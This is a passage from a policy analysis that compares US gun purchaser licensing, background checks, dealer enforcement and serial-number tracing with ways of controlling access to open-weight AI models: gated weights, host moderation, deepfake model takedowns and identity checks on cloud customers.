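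*Purchaser licensing, point-of-sale background check laws, and firearm homicide and suicide* (McCourt, Crifasi and colleagues, 2020) studied both states again with data from 1985 to 2017. It also covered Maryland and Pennsylvania, which had extended background checks to all handgun transfers in the mid-1990s without requiring a licence. Including them allowed a comparison of licensing with background checks alone.

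The researchers estimated that gun homicide was 28 percent lower in Connecticut because of its licensing law and 47 percent higher in Missouri because it repealed its own. They estimated that gun suicide was 23 to 41 percent lower in Connecticut and 24 percent higher in Missouri. When they repeated the Connecticut analysis on 32 comparison states, none showed a larger fall in gun homicide, a result that chance alone would produce about one time in 33.

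The background check laws had no consistent relationship with deaths. In Maryland, gun homicide rose by 17.5 percent, according to *Gun Licensing Laws Help Keep Murders, Suicides Down*, a news story on the website of OrthoAtlanta, a medical practice. Something other than the checks on private buyers probably caused that rise, and other factors could also explain the results in the states where they favour licensing.

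### Why the estimates differ

| Study | State | Years after the change | Comparison | Estimated effect on gun homicide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rudolph and colleagues | Connecticut, law adopted | First 10 | Weighted average of five states | 40% lower |
| McCourt and colleagues | Connecticut, law adopted | 22 | Weighted average of states | 28% lower |
| Webster, Crifasi and Vernick | Missouri, law repealed | To 2010 | 43 states | 23% higher |
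| McCourt and colleagues | Missouri, law repealed | To 2016 | Weighted average of states | 47% higher |

The two Connecticut figures cover different periods. The 40 percent estimate stops in 2005, and critics complained that the researchers had chosen an end date that made the effect look larger. Adding another 12 years shrank the effect but didn't remove it. The results also depend on the choice of comparison states. The 40 percent figure compares Connecticut with Rhode Island, New Hampshire, Nevada, Maryland and California, and Maryland changed its own gun laws a year after Connecticut did. Connecticut also made growing use of a separate law that lets police temporarily take guns from people who threaten to harm themselves or others, which may explain some of the later fall in suicides.

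The estimated effect of Missouri's 2007 repeal grows as the study period gets longer. *Examining a Hypothesized Causal Chain for the Effects of the 2007 Repeal* (Li, Small and colleagues, 2023) compared Missouri with the eight states most like it in poverty, policing, gun laws and similar respects. It found 0.7 extra gun homicides a year per 100,000 people from 2008 to 2013, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and 1.55 from 2008 to 2019, which was clearly significant. For the average to rise that much, the figure for 2014 to 2019 must have been about 2.4, more than three times the figure for 2008 to 2013.

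This may be because guns built up in the wrong hands year after year without licensing. But in August 2014 a police officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, a suburb of St. Louis, and the unrest and changes in policing that followed may have raised violence whatever the gun laws. The studies can't fully separate the two effects.

Killings without guns offer a rough check on the repeal's estimated effect, because a licensing law should have little effect on them. McCourt and colleagues found that these killings also rose in Missouri after the repeal, by 18 percent. If whatever drove that rise also pushed up gun homicide by 18 percent, the repeal would account for an increase of 25 percent (1.47 ÷ 1.18 = 1.25) instead of 47 percent.

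That is close to the 2014 estimate of 23 percent and to the 27 percent increase that, according to Webster, *Evaluating Missouri's Handgun Purchaser Law* (2019) found. The 2019 study addressed the problem that a national event, such as a recession, can affect violent states more than peaceful ones. It used a method called bracketing, which compares Missouri with one group of states that had less gun homicide before the repeal and another that had more. Such an event should bias the two comparisons in opposite directions, so the true effect should lie between them.

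Williams, an economist outside the Johns Hopkins group, found a different pattern in St. Louis and Kansas City, where gun homicides of Black residents rose by 19 percent after the repeal while killings of Black residents by other means fell by 22 percent. This is consistent with people switching from other weapons to guns. Gun homicides rose by 13.2 a year per 100,000 Black residents, while killings by other means fell by only 3.8. Williams found no clear overall change for white residents. The most defensible estimate is that Missouri's gun homicides rose by about a quarter, but it comes from only one state.

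### Where the extra guns came from

If licensing keeps guns from prohibited buyers, ending it should change which guns police recover. A gun recovered at a crime scene within a year of its first sale may well have come from a straw purchase. Li and colleagues found that after the repeal, the share of such guns rose by 10 percentage points more in Missouri than in similar states, which they estimated at roughly 600 to 1,000 guns a year. The share of Missouri's crime guns that came from shops in the state also rose, as one would expect once local purchases became easier. That increase was 11 percentage points up to 2013, but only 5 points, with more uncertainty, when the researchers included the years to 2019. They suspect that a large police department stopped sending guns to be traced after the events in Ferguson.

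This evidence has weaknesses. Li and colleagues had reliable data for only one year before the repeal, 2006. Legal sales also grew. Williams found that background checks for handguns at Missouri dealers doubled, while checks for other guns did not. When shops sell more handguns, more of the guns in circulation are new, so police recover more new ones even if the share that goes to criminals stays the same. Missouri also widened its self-defence law in 2007, although the 2014 evaluation linked that change to only about three more justifiable homicides a year.

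Maryland, which introduced handgun licences in 2013, provides some support from the other direction. Webster reports that the number of guns reaching criminals within a year of a sale in the state then fell by 76 percent. In a survey of people on parole or probation in Baltimore, 40 percent said the law had made it harder to get a gun.

The effect on deaths in Maryland is less clear. *Examining the impacts of firearm purchaser licensing laws on firearm deaths* (Kennedy, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) covers people aged 15 to 24 in four states. Gun homicides and suicides fell in Connecticut after it adopted licensing, and gun suicides rose in Missouri after it repealed its licensing law. The results for Maryland and Michigan were mixed. In 2013 Michigan stopped requiring a licence only for purchases from dealers and kept the requirement for private sales.

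*Association of firearm purchaser licensing laws with intimate partner homicide* (Oliphant, Crifasi and colleagues, 2025) covers the same four states. In Missouri, gun killings by a current or former partner rose 28 percent after the repeal, and partner killings of all kinds rose 21 percent. The increase in gun killings was evident among Black victims but not white ones. Gun killings by partners did not change significantly in the other three states.

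Local events may explain part of the contrast between Missouri and Maryland. Killings in Baltimore jumped in 2015 after Freddie Gray, a young Black man, died from injuries suffered in police custody. Maryland had introduced licensing less than two years earlier, so the surge would hide any benefit of the law. In Missouri, which had dropped licensing, the violence after Ferguson would make the repeal look more harmful than it was.

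### What RAND concludes, and what critics object to

RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) rated the evidence that purchase licences reduce adult suicides as "limited". By January 2026, RAND had become more confident that the laws may reduce gun homicides and total homicides. We Are The Mighty, a news site for military readers, gives the new rating as "limited" for both, a level that a single sound study can support. Background checks by dealers are rated higher, at "moderate", even though McCourt and colleagues found better results for licensing than for wider checks. The ratings measure confidence in the evidence, and there is less evidence on licensing because few states have changed their licensing laws.

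*Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, a review of research using the method, makes the same point. The four licensing studies it covers all favour the laws, but between them they look at only Connecticut and Missouri. Many of the studies also share authors, and Webster took part in most of the studies of both states.

Gun-rights groups suspect that the researchers picked a convenient state. CPRC's *Bloomberg's School of Public Health Cherry Picked Claim* (2015), from a research group founded by the economist John Lott, objects that the study looked at only one of about ten states with licensing. NSSF's *Weak Bloomberg Study Draws Unfounded Conclusions* (2015), from the gun industry's trade association, adds that the researchers chose years and variables to suit their conclusion. But there is a good reason to study Connecticut, because most of the other states had required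 licences for decades and so have no recent period without licensing to use as a comparison. Iowa repealed its law in 2021 and North Carolina in 2023, and results from those states would be a valuable independent test.

Because few states have changed their licensing laws, another approach is to compare many states at once. *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* (Siegel, 2024) compared 48 states and found less gun homicide where buyers needed a permit, but not where the state only required background checks for every sale. This comparison doesn't rely on Missouri, but states with little violence and few gun owners may find it easier to pass a licensing law, which could explain their lower homicide rates.

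Licensing also burdens every applicant, and nearly all of them are law-abiding. They lose time and sometimes pay fees, and a person who has just received a threat may not be able to wait for approval. Officials can abuse any discretion the law gives them. Supporters of repeal in North Carolina argued that sheriffs had used theirs to refuse Black applicants. Still, in surveys from 2013 to 2019, 75 percent of gun owners in states with handgun licensing approved of it.

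The legal challenge became stronger in 2022, when the Supreme Court, in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen*, struck down a New York rule that gave licences to carry a gun only to people who could show a special need. Under the Court's new test, a gun law must be "consistent with the Nation's historical tradition of firearm regulation" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Major Gun Cases in 2026 Pose Questions for Courts Nationwide*, 2025). But the Court said in a footnote that its ruling did not cast doubt on "shall-issue" systems, which must grant a licence to anyone who meets fixed conditions. The footnote concerned licences to carry a gun, and courts have since had to decide whether it also protects licences to buy one.

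So far, appeals courts have mostly decided that it does:

- A panel of judges struck down Maryland's licensing law in November 2023, as Cox and Rizzo, in *Federal judges overturn Maryland handgun licensing law*, reported. The full court reversed that decision in 2024.
- In September 2025 another appeals court let New York keep enforcing its pistol licence rules, which include an interview, character references and 18 hours of training, according to Bloomberg Tax's *NY Gun Permit Requirements Can Be Enforced, Says Second Circuit* (2025).
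- In September 2026 a third upheld two rules in Hawaii. Buyers there have 30 days to use a handgun permit and must then bring the gun in for inspection.

In *Ninth Circuit Reverses Course, Upholds Hawaii's Bizarre Gun Purchasing Restrictions*, a commentary on a gun-rights site, Edwards (2026) argues that the Hawaii ruling reversed the burden of proof set by *Bruen*, making gun owners prove that the rules were abusive when the state should have had to justify them. The federal government has now joined the challengers. That same month, it sued Minnesota and its two largest cities over the state's permits for buying handguns and certain rifles, according to CBS News' *Federal government sues Minnesota over firearm permit laws, citing Second Amendment* (2026).

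### Weights for approved users only

The best-known attempt to license access to a model's weights is Meta's release of LLaMA, a family of language models announced in February 2023. Researchers at universities, public bodies, civil-society groups and company laboratories could apply for the weights if they agreed not to use the models commercially, and Meta decided each case individually. About a week after the announcement, someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link used BitTorrent, which has people who download a file also pass pieces of it to each other, so there is no central server to shut down.

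Meta asked websites to remove copies and kept accepting applications, but people no longer needed its approval. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smallest LLaMA model on laptops. In July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

A model can also leak through an approved customer. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, soon confirmed that it was a compressed version of one of the company's older models, and that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. Mistral had watermarked that copy. A watermark may help a developer identify who leaked a file, but it doesn't allow the developer to retrieve it.

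An approval process for one model also doesn't restrict much once a rival publishes an equivalent without one. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins and how they bind to other molecules. In November 2024 the company published the model's code but gave the weights only to academic researchers who applied and promised not to use them commercially. In the same month, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, a model of similar accuracy that anyone could download and use.

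The most common gates are also much weaker than a gun licence. Hugging Face lets developers require users to log in, share an email address and accept the terms before downloading a model. Developers can review each request or have the site approve them all automatically. An email address proves little about who someone is, and a stated purpose proves even less. Meta gated Llama 2 this way, and other users soon posted ungated copies, which the model's licence allowed.

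Even with a stricter identity check, developers would have few records to check an applicant against. The police can search for convictions and court orders that make someone ineligible to own a gun, but no comparable record exists of people who have misused AI. Developers tend to rely on an applicant's employer or university instead, which excludes independent researchers and doesn't rule out a careless or dishonest employee.

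### When one copy is enough

Gun licensing can fail often and still do some good. A straw purchaser who wants to supply ten people must obtain ten guns, and each purchase costs money and adds to the risk of getting caught. If licensing stops half of these purchases, about half as many guns reach prohibited buyers. Model weights can be copied freely, so the first leak supplies everyone, and stopping half the leaks may achieve nothing.

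Suppose a developer approves 1,000 people, each of whom has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the file within a year. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 percent. If 1,000 licensed gun buyers were equally reliable and each bought one gun, about one gun would reach someone without a license. The developer could reduce the chance of a leak to 2 percent by approving only 20 people, but the model would then hardly be open-weight.

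Revocation fails in the same way for open weights. If Connecticut revokes a licence, the holder can't lawfully buy another handgun, and police can collect the ones they already own. A developer can cancel a user's permission to hold a set of weights, but it can't recall the file.

Licensing works better when the approved person never receives the model's weights. If the model stays on the developer's servers, users need permission each time they use it, and the developer can check who they are. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required some business customers to verify their identity with a government-issued document before using certain advanced models in their own software. Researchers who need to examine the weights could do so on machines the developer controls, but they would lose some privacy and independence, which are among the main reasons people want open weights.

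Staged access to the weights could still give defenders a short head start. A developer that plans to publish a model with strong cyber capabilities could first give it to a few security teams, so they can find and fix flaws before the release. Access would need to stay restricted for only a few weeks, and a leak would just bring the release forward. For a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, a few weeks would be far too short to prepare a vaccine.

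## Background checks, and the duties of dealers and hosts

In most US states a gun buyer needs no licence, so the main barrier at a shop is the dealer's background check. Hosts, the companies that store or run open-weight models, also stand between maker and user, and some proposals would give them similar duties. Extending gun checks to private sales has had no clear effect on crime, but pressure on the few dealers who sold the most crime guns has cut the supply of new guns to criminals. Pressure on hosts has also changed what they offer, but this mainly affects users who won't look elsewhere.

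### At the dealer's counter

The buyer shows photo identification and states on ATF's Form 4473 whether they are the person who will actually own the gun and whether anything disqualifies them, such as a conviction for a felony or domestic violence, or a commitment to a psychiatric hospital. Lying on the form is a crime. The dealer then contacts the FBI, or in some states a state agency, which searches national files of criminal records, warrants, protection orders and people the law bars for other reasons.

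A background check returns "proceed", "denied" or "delayed". A delay often means that a record is incomplete, for example because it shows an arrest but not whether a court convicted the person. In 2015, Dylann Roof's check was delayed, and the dealer was allowed to sell him a pistol after three business days without a final answer. Roof used it to kill nine people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina. He had admitted to possessing drugs, which should have blocked the purchase, but the FBI's examiner didn't find the police report in time.

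In 2017 the FBI failed to finish 310,232 checks within three business days, according to NRA-ILA. It denied 103,985 purchases that year, a little over 1 percent of those it checked, and asked ATF to retrieve guns from 6,004 delayed buyers. NRA-ILA infers that about 98 percent of delayed buyers were eligible. That is probably too high, because some dealers refuse to sell without an answer, so their ineligible customers are not counted among the 6,004. The FBI also deletes unresolved checks after about three months without learning whether the buyer was eligible.

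Congress tightened parts of the background check system in 2022. For some buyers under 21, the dealer must now wait up to ten business days while the FBI investigates further, according to the Department of Justice. The FBI must also tell local police within 24 hours when a purchase is denied, according to the Illinois State Police. Before that change, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found that about 112,000 denials in fiscal year 2017 led to only 12 federal prosecutions by the following June.

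The system has handled more than 500 million checks and issued more than two million denials since 1998, according to NTD's *Gun Background Checks on Black Friday at Record Low* (2025). Those denials don't show how many people went without a gun, because someone a shop turns away can still try a private seller.

### Checks on private sales

Federal law requires no check when the seller isn't a licensed dealer. Surveys suggest that 28 to 43 percent of guns come from sources other than dealers (Charbonneau, McCort and colleagues, 2026, *A synthetic control study of the effects of comprehensive background check policies*). A comprehensive background check law usually requires a private buyer and seller to go to a dealer, who runs the check as if selling the gun.

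If everyone obeyed a comprehensive background check law, the number of checks would rise by 39 percent where 28 percent of transfers had previously gone unchecked (28 ÷ 72), and by 75 percent where 43 percent had. The increase would be somewhat smaller where the law exempts gifts between relatives. The actual increases were smaller than these estimates. *Effect on background checks of newly-enacted comprehensive background check policies* (Castillo-Carniglia, Webster and Wintemute, 2019) examined handgun checks in Oregon and Washington from 1999 to 2018 and found an increase in Oregon but not in Washington. An earlier study with the same lead author found an increase of 22 to 34 percent in Delaware, depending on the type of gun, and no overall change in Washington or Colorado.

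The researchers suspected that many people were ignoring the law or that the authorities weren't enforcing it. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, which reviews these studies, mentions that opponents in Washington had held a rally in the state capital called "I will not comply".

Studies of single states have mostly found no fall in gun homicide either. In 1991 California extended checks to private sales and barred people convicted of violent misdemeanours from buying guns for ten years. In another 2019 study, Castillo-Carniglia and colleagues found no net change in the state's gun homicide rate over the next decade. Gun suicides were about 11 percent lower than in a weighted average of other states, but suicides by other means fell by a similar amount, so the checks probably weren't the cause. Indiana and Tennessee repealed their background check laws in 1998, and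 gun homicide there did not clearly change.

Charbonneau and colleagues studied gun robberies and gun assaults, which are much more common than homicides. They applied a version of the synthetic control method to Colorado, Delaware, Oregon, Vermont and Washington, which all extended background checks between 2013 and 2018. After the laws took effect, the states averaged 0.5 more gun robberies and 0.4 more gun assaults per 100,000 people than expected, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Knife assaults and robberies without a gun, which the laws shouldn't affect, showed no clear change.

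This result is uncertain. The margin of error for gun robberies runs from 9.7 fewer to 8.4 more per 100,000, and the average rate was roughly 30, so the data are consistent with either a fall of nearly a third or a rise of more than a quarter. The crime figures are also poor because police forces report them voluntarily. In one state, more than 60 percent of the data on gun assaults was missing.

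Among studies that compare many states at once, four that Charbonneau and colleagues cite found lower homicide rates where private sales required a check, while others found no benefit. Rosanna Smart, the lead author of RAND's review, called the evidence for checks on private handgun sales "moderate" in a 2023 interview for Governing's *What Does Research Say About Gun Policies That Really Work?*, three years before the five-state study came out.

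Weak compliance explains the results well in Washington and Colorado, where the law hardly changed what people did, but less well in Delaware and Oregon, where more buyers went through a check and gun crime still didn't clearly fall. Yet denying someone a gun does seem to make that person less likely to offend later. A 1999 study by Mona Wright, Garen Wintemute and Frederick Rivara compared Californians who were denied a handgun because of a felony conviction with buyers who had a felony arrest but no conviction. The buyers were 20 to 25 percent more likely to be arrested later for a gun crime or a violent crime, even though their records were less serious. The laws most likely had weak results because too few dangerous people ever face a check that would stop them.

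### Where offenders get their guns

A federal survey of prisoners supports that explanation. In *Source and Use of Firearms Involved in Crimes* (2019), Mariel Alper and Lauren Glaze of the Bureau of Justice Statistics report the answers of people who were in state and federal prisons in 2016. About 21 percent had possessed a gun during their offence, and they had got it from these sources:

| Source of the gun | Share |
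|---|---|
| The street or the underground market | 43% |
| A relative or friend, including gifts | 25% |
| A shop, pawnshop, flea market or gun show | 10% |
| Found at the scene of the crime | 7% |
| Theft | 6% |
| Other | The remainder |

Gun shows, which feature heavily in arguments about private sales, supplied less than 1 percent of the prisoners' guns. The survey relies on prisoners' own accounts, and it records only the last transfer of each gun. A pistol that someone bought on the street may have left a shop a week earlier through a straw purchase. The retail share would presumably also be higher if shops didn't check their customers.

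A rough calculation shows how much a check could achieve. Imagine 1,000 people who are each about to get a gun and use it in a crime, and assume that:

- 100 of them try a dealer and 250 ask a friend or relative, while the rest use sources that no check reaches
- a check blocks 40 percent of those who undergo one
- half of the people whom it blocks find a gun elsewhere

The dealer check blocks 40 people, and 20 of them end up without a gun. If the state extends checks to sales by friends and relatives, and half of those sellers comply, 125 more people face a check. The extended check blocks 50 of them and leaves 25 without a gun, which is 2.5 percent of the original 1,000. Full compliance would double that share to 5 percent.

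Only the first assumption is based on data, and real laws often exempt relatives. But a study with a margin of error of nearly 30 percent in each direction would not detect an effect this small. The effect could still be worth having, since 2.5 percent of gun homicides in the United States is several hundred deaths a year.

### The dealers behind most traced guns

A small number of dealers sell a disproportionate share of crime guns. In *Commerce in Firearms in the United States* (2000), ATF reported that 1.2 percent of dealers had sold 57 percent of the guns that it traced to active dealers in 1998. About 85 percent of dealers had no traces. A large shop in a violent city will have more traces than a small rural one however careful it is, but sales volume and location don't account for all the difference.

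One such shop, Badger Guns & Ammo near Milwaukee, stopped selling the small, cheap handguns known as "Saturday night specials" in May 1999, after publicity about its record. Daniel Webster, Jon Vernick and Maria Bulzacchelli found that the number of new guns passing from the shop to criminals fell by 76 percent. The flow of new guns to criminals across Milwaukee fell by 44 percent, so other shops did not make up the difference.

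Other dealers changed under legal pressure. In the late 1990s, Chicago and Detroit sent undercover officers into suburban gun shops to imitate straw purchases. Typically one officer chose the gun and paid, while another with a clean record filled in the form. The cities then sued the dealers who made these sales. Webster and colleagues found that the flow of new guns to criminals in Chicago dropped abruptly by 46 percent. In Detroit it declined gradually, and in Gary, Indiana, which had run similar stings, it didn't clearly change. New York later used the same tactic against dealers in other states, most of whom settled and accepted outside monitoring. Webster and Vernick found that guns from these shops became more than 80 percent less likely to turn up in a New York crime soon after their sale.

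These studies measure new guns in criminal hands, and none shows that fewer people were shot. Criminals can use old guns instead, and the cities that ran stings may have changed their policing in other ways at the same time. Still, the effects are large and appear in several places. They also come from enforcing existing rules against a few sellers, which is cheaper than checking millions more buyers.

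### What hosts check and remove

Open-weight models also pass through a small number of businesses, but a host has few records to check a user against. It can examine the model file, and if it runs the model itself, it can also see users' requests and the model's responses.

Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malware, which protects the person downloading a model but doesn't show what the model can do. To control harmful capabilities, the company relies largely on its written policy and on users' reports. The policy prohibits models designed to break into computer systems or write malicious code. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the site had more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. In early October the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 advertised for "offensive cyber".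 It left up other models from the same uploader and similar ones from other people, and didn't explain the difference when Stokel-Walker asked. A model without safeguards isn't necessarily designed for attacks, so the policy leaves the company a lot of room for judgement.

Hugging Face has more control over Spaces, which lets people use models in a web browser without downloading them. AI Forensics, a European group that investigates technology platforms, tested Spaces in *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) much as the cities tested gun dealers. The group gave an AI-generated picture of a woman to the models behind nine of the most prominent image-editing Spaces and asked for a topless version. Seven produced one. In a wider review of nearly 500 Spaces, only 3 percent showed any sign of checking the images they produced.

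The researchers also set up Spaces, which they didn't advertise as sexual, and monitored what people requested. Of the requests, 73 percent were sexual, and 83 percent of those were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Almost 7 percent of the sexual requests involved a minor.

Senator Margaret Hassan put these findings to the company in a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026). She noted that Hugging Face had reportedly said it was technically unable to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. A week later, AI Forensics released a prototype that automatically found Spaces capable of producing such images. Testing each tool is much easier than inspecting every request, and a host could do it before making the tool public.

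### Payment firms and re-uploads

Civitai, a site for sharing image models, is an example of a host that did change its rules. *Deepfakes on Demand*, a University of Oxford study (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), found 34,439 model variants tagged "Celebrity" on the site at the end of 2024. Nearly all were meant to imitate real people, and users had downloaded them almost 15 million times. Of about 2,100 deepfake models from Civitai and Hugging Face that the study examined more closely, 96 percent imitated women. Most were small add-on files that alter an existing model. A person with a good consumer graphics card could make one in as little as 15 minutes from as few as 20 photographs.

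Civitai's policy at the time banned suggestive images of real people but did not clearly ban models that could produce them, so an uploader could comply by choosing innocent sample pictures. The site enforced its ban on photorealistic depictions of minors, and the Oxford researchers found no models designed to produce them. Uploading was also concentrated, though less so than sales of crime guns. One user had uploaded 975 of the celebrity models, but 2,804 people had uploaded at least one.

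Card processors were the main force behind the change. Civitai tightened its rules in April 2025 under pressure from them but lost its own processor the following month, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported. It then banned models of real people, attributing the decision partly to payment firms and partly to new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models.

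Users had organised to save the deleted models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that by July more than 5,000 were on Hugging Face under names such as "Test model". Searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name wouldn't reveal them, so users had to know about a separate website that matched each deleted model to its new location.

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, later measured this kind of copying across eight hosts. They found 23,947 image models advertised for purposes that at least one major host bans or restricts, and 41 percent were copies that one host had taken from another. The total is a poor measure of danger because it includes legal pornography and models that imitate cartoon characters. A more useful finding is that one archive site listed 8,318 of the models and kept 12 percent of those available after Civitai had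 removed them.

The archive depends on other companies for storage, however. It linked to Hugging Face copies of about a quarter of the models it listed, and just 424 accounts had uploaded those copies. Hugging Face could disrupt much of the archive by acting against a few hundred users, just as the cities concentrated on a few dealers. Wang and colleagues also recommend that hosts share hashes of the models they remove. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so a second host could recognise an exact copy even if it had been renamed. Changing a single weight would change the hash, so sharing hashes works well against bulk copying but poorly against anybody who understands the method.

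### Identifying cloud customers

People who can't run a large model at home must rent computers, so another option is to require cloud companies to know who their customers are. Banks already have such a duty. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud companies verify customers who use very large amounts of computing power and report suspicious cases. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train powerful models that could help with cyberattacks. A year later, it still hadn't made the rule final.

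Both proposals focus on training new models, which takes thousands of chips for weeks. Running an existing model takes far less. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, puts the minimum memory for running that model at 217 gigabytes. Three 80-gigabyte data-centre chips would be enough, and an order that small looks like ordinary business. The cloud company would know who was paying, but it normally doesn't look at what customers run on the machines they rent.

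A host that runs the model and sells access to it can see much more, including new accounts, payments and patterns of use. Stout argues in *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) that this often makes such companies best placed to stop abuse. Some hosts don't appear to use that position. Wang and colleagues found that a single commercial service offered 3,928 of the image models in their study.

Stout cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Identity checks would make it harder to open that many accounts, but a criminal could still use a stolen identity or, as in a straw purchase, pay someone with a clean record to sign up.

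### Would a ban on hosts work?

MacCarthy makes the most direct case for giving hosts such duties. MacCarthy argues that anyone who wants a dangerous open-weight model must either download it from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on servers from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Because US law can reach all of these businesses, the argument goes, a ban on models that fail a safety assessment would drive those models underground, where ordinary users would find them about as unattractive as stolen credit cards.

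Civitai's experience partly supports this. Of at least 50,000 deleted models, only about a tenth had reappeared on Hugging Face two months later, and under names that hid their purpose. But those were niche files, many of which few people would bother to save. Thousands of people download a leading language model in its first days, and any of them can share it by BitTorrent, as someone did with LLaMA, so host rules would work much better if they stopped the first upload.

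Users also don't need an American host. Alibaba runs its own download site, ModelScope, and most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. MacCarthy accepts that companies outside US jurisdiction are the real enforcement problem and proposes cooperating with China. Without that cooperation, a ban would mostly move users to other websites.

Whether MacCarthy's claim about cloud servers holds depends on the size of the model. An image model runs on a gaming computer, so no cloud company is involved. GLM-5.3 is too big for nearly all home machines, but in 2025 Apple began selling a desktop computer with up to 512 gigabytes of memory for around $10,000, which a ransomware gang could afford, though a curious teenager could not.

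The ban would also have to survive in court. Stout argues that US sanctions law exempts informational materials, an exemption that could protect a free model file, and that restrictions on services and transactions have a better chance. If so, the law would be stronger against hosts that run a model for customers than against hosts that only offer a file for download.

MacCarthy is therefore right about casual users and legitimate businesses, but mostly wrong about determined attackers. How much that matters depends on the harm. The people who sent sexual requests to AI Forensics' Spaces were using a free tool they had come across in a browser, and many would probably give up if it refused. Rules for hosts could thus prevent a large share of deepfake abuse even if every banned model remained available somewhere. Skilled criminals who want help with a cyberattack will look harder and can pay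 for hardware. A single determined person could cause a catastrophe with a biological weapon, so deterring the casual majority would offer little protection.

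## Serial numbers and tracing

Unlike checks on buyers and rules for hosts, tracing starts after a gun or model has been misused. When police recover a gun, they use its serial number to find the first person who bought it from a shop. In the United States, ATF can name that buyer for about four in five guns. Developers can mark models too, and some of these marks survive fine-tuning and compression. But the marks identify only the model and its developer, because nobody keeps a useful record of who holds a copy of an open-weight model.

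### From a recovered gun to its first buyer

Since 1968, federal law has required makers and importers to put a serial number on every gun. Police who recover a gun send this number and a description to ATF's National Tracing Center, which works through the supply chain:

1. The maker or importer finds the number in its records and names the wholesaler that received the gun.
2. The wholesaler names the dealer.
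3. The dealer looks up the sale and finds the Form 4473 that the buyer filled in.

The trace ends there, so if the buyer later sold the gun privately or had it stolen, detectives have to find that out themselves. Many large makers and wholesalers speed up the early steps by letting the centre search their records online by serial number, according to ATF's *National Tracing Center Fact Sheet* (2025).

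A dealer who closes for good must send their sales records to ATF. ATF's *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis* reports that staff used such records to complete 46 percent of the traces requested in 2022 and 2023. According to ATF's *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026), the agency's tracing centre held about 1.3 billion images of these records in June 2025 and was receiving about 6.8 million more records each month. Staff can look up records by serial number or dealer, but not by buyer's name.

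Congress wanted it that way. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Federal Gun Registry Prohibitions and ATF Record Retention Requirements* (2024) lists four provisions that prevent a national register of most guns:

- A budget provision dating from fiscal year 1979, and permanent since 2012, bars ATF from spending money to centralise dealers' records.
- The Firearms Owners' Protection Act of 1986 bars new rules that would register guns, owners or sales.
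- The Brady Act of 1993, which created the background check system, bars the government from using the checks to build a register.
- Another budget provision makes the FBI destroy the identifying details of approved buyers within 24 hours.

The US government registers machine guns and a few other restricted weapons, but not most guns. Gun-rights groups fear that a general register would lead to confiscation. GAO (2016) audited the tracing systems and confirmed that ATF stores closed dealers' records as images that it can't search by name, but the groups have remained suspicious.

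In May 2026, ATF proposed to destroy closed dealers' records after 20 or 30 years and to let working dealers discard theirs at the same age. It argues that old records are becoming less useful because 89 percent of successful traces in fiscal year 2025 relied on records less than 20 years old. Parsons (2026) replies in *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable*, on Everytown's news site, that the other 11 percent still amounts to more than 50,000 traces a year. On ATF's figures for fiscal year 2024, a 20-year limit would have prevented about 11 percent of successful traces and a 30-year limit about 6 percent. The stored records came up again at a House hearing in November, which Knighton (2026) covered for a gun-rights site in *House Oversight Hearing on ATF Record Retention Unveils Stunning Facts*.

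### How many traces succeed

Police in the United States and abroad sent ATF 654,879 trace requests in fiscal year 2025, according to ATF's *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2025*. Success rates have risen slowly. ATF found a buyer for 75 percent of the guns that US police recovered in 2017 and for 80 percent of those from 2023. ATF's *Crime Guns Recovered and Traced Within the United States and Its Territories* (2024) gives the reasons for failure among 1.9 million requests from 2017 to 2021:

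| Result of the trace | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| ATF identified a buyer | 77.1% |
| Police sent incomplete or invalid details | 7.2% |
| The dealer had no record | 5.0% |
| The gun was too old | 3.4% |
| The serial number was partial or erased | 2.5% |
| The gun led to a public body, such as a police force | 1.3% |
| Other | 3.4% |

Erased serial numbers cause fewer failed traces than clerical mistakes do. Most criminals evidently don't bother to file the number off, perhaps because the trace will lead to somebody else. Police have also been recovering many more homemade guns than they used to, and these may have no serial number at all.

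### Time-to-crime

Time-to-crime is the interval between a gun's last known sale by a licensed dealer and the day police recover it. People who pay several hundred dollars for a pistol rarely give it up within months, so a short interval suggests a straw purchase. ATF treats anything under three years as a possible sign of trafficking. It also looks at whether the gun crossed a state line and whether the buyer bought several handguns at once. Dealers must report anyone who buys two or more handguns within five business days. Guns bought this way made up nearly 10 percent of those ATF traced to a buyer in 2023.

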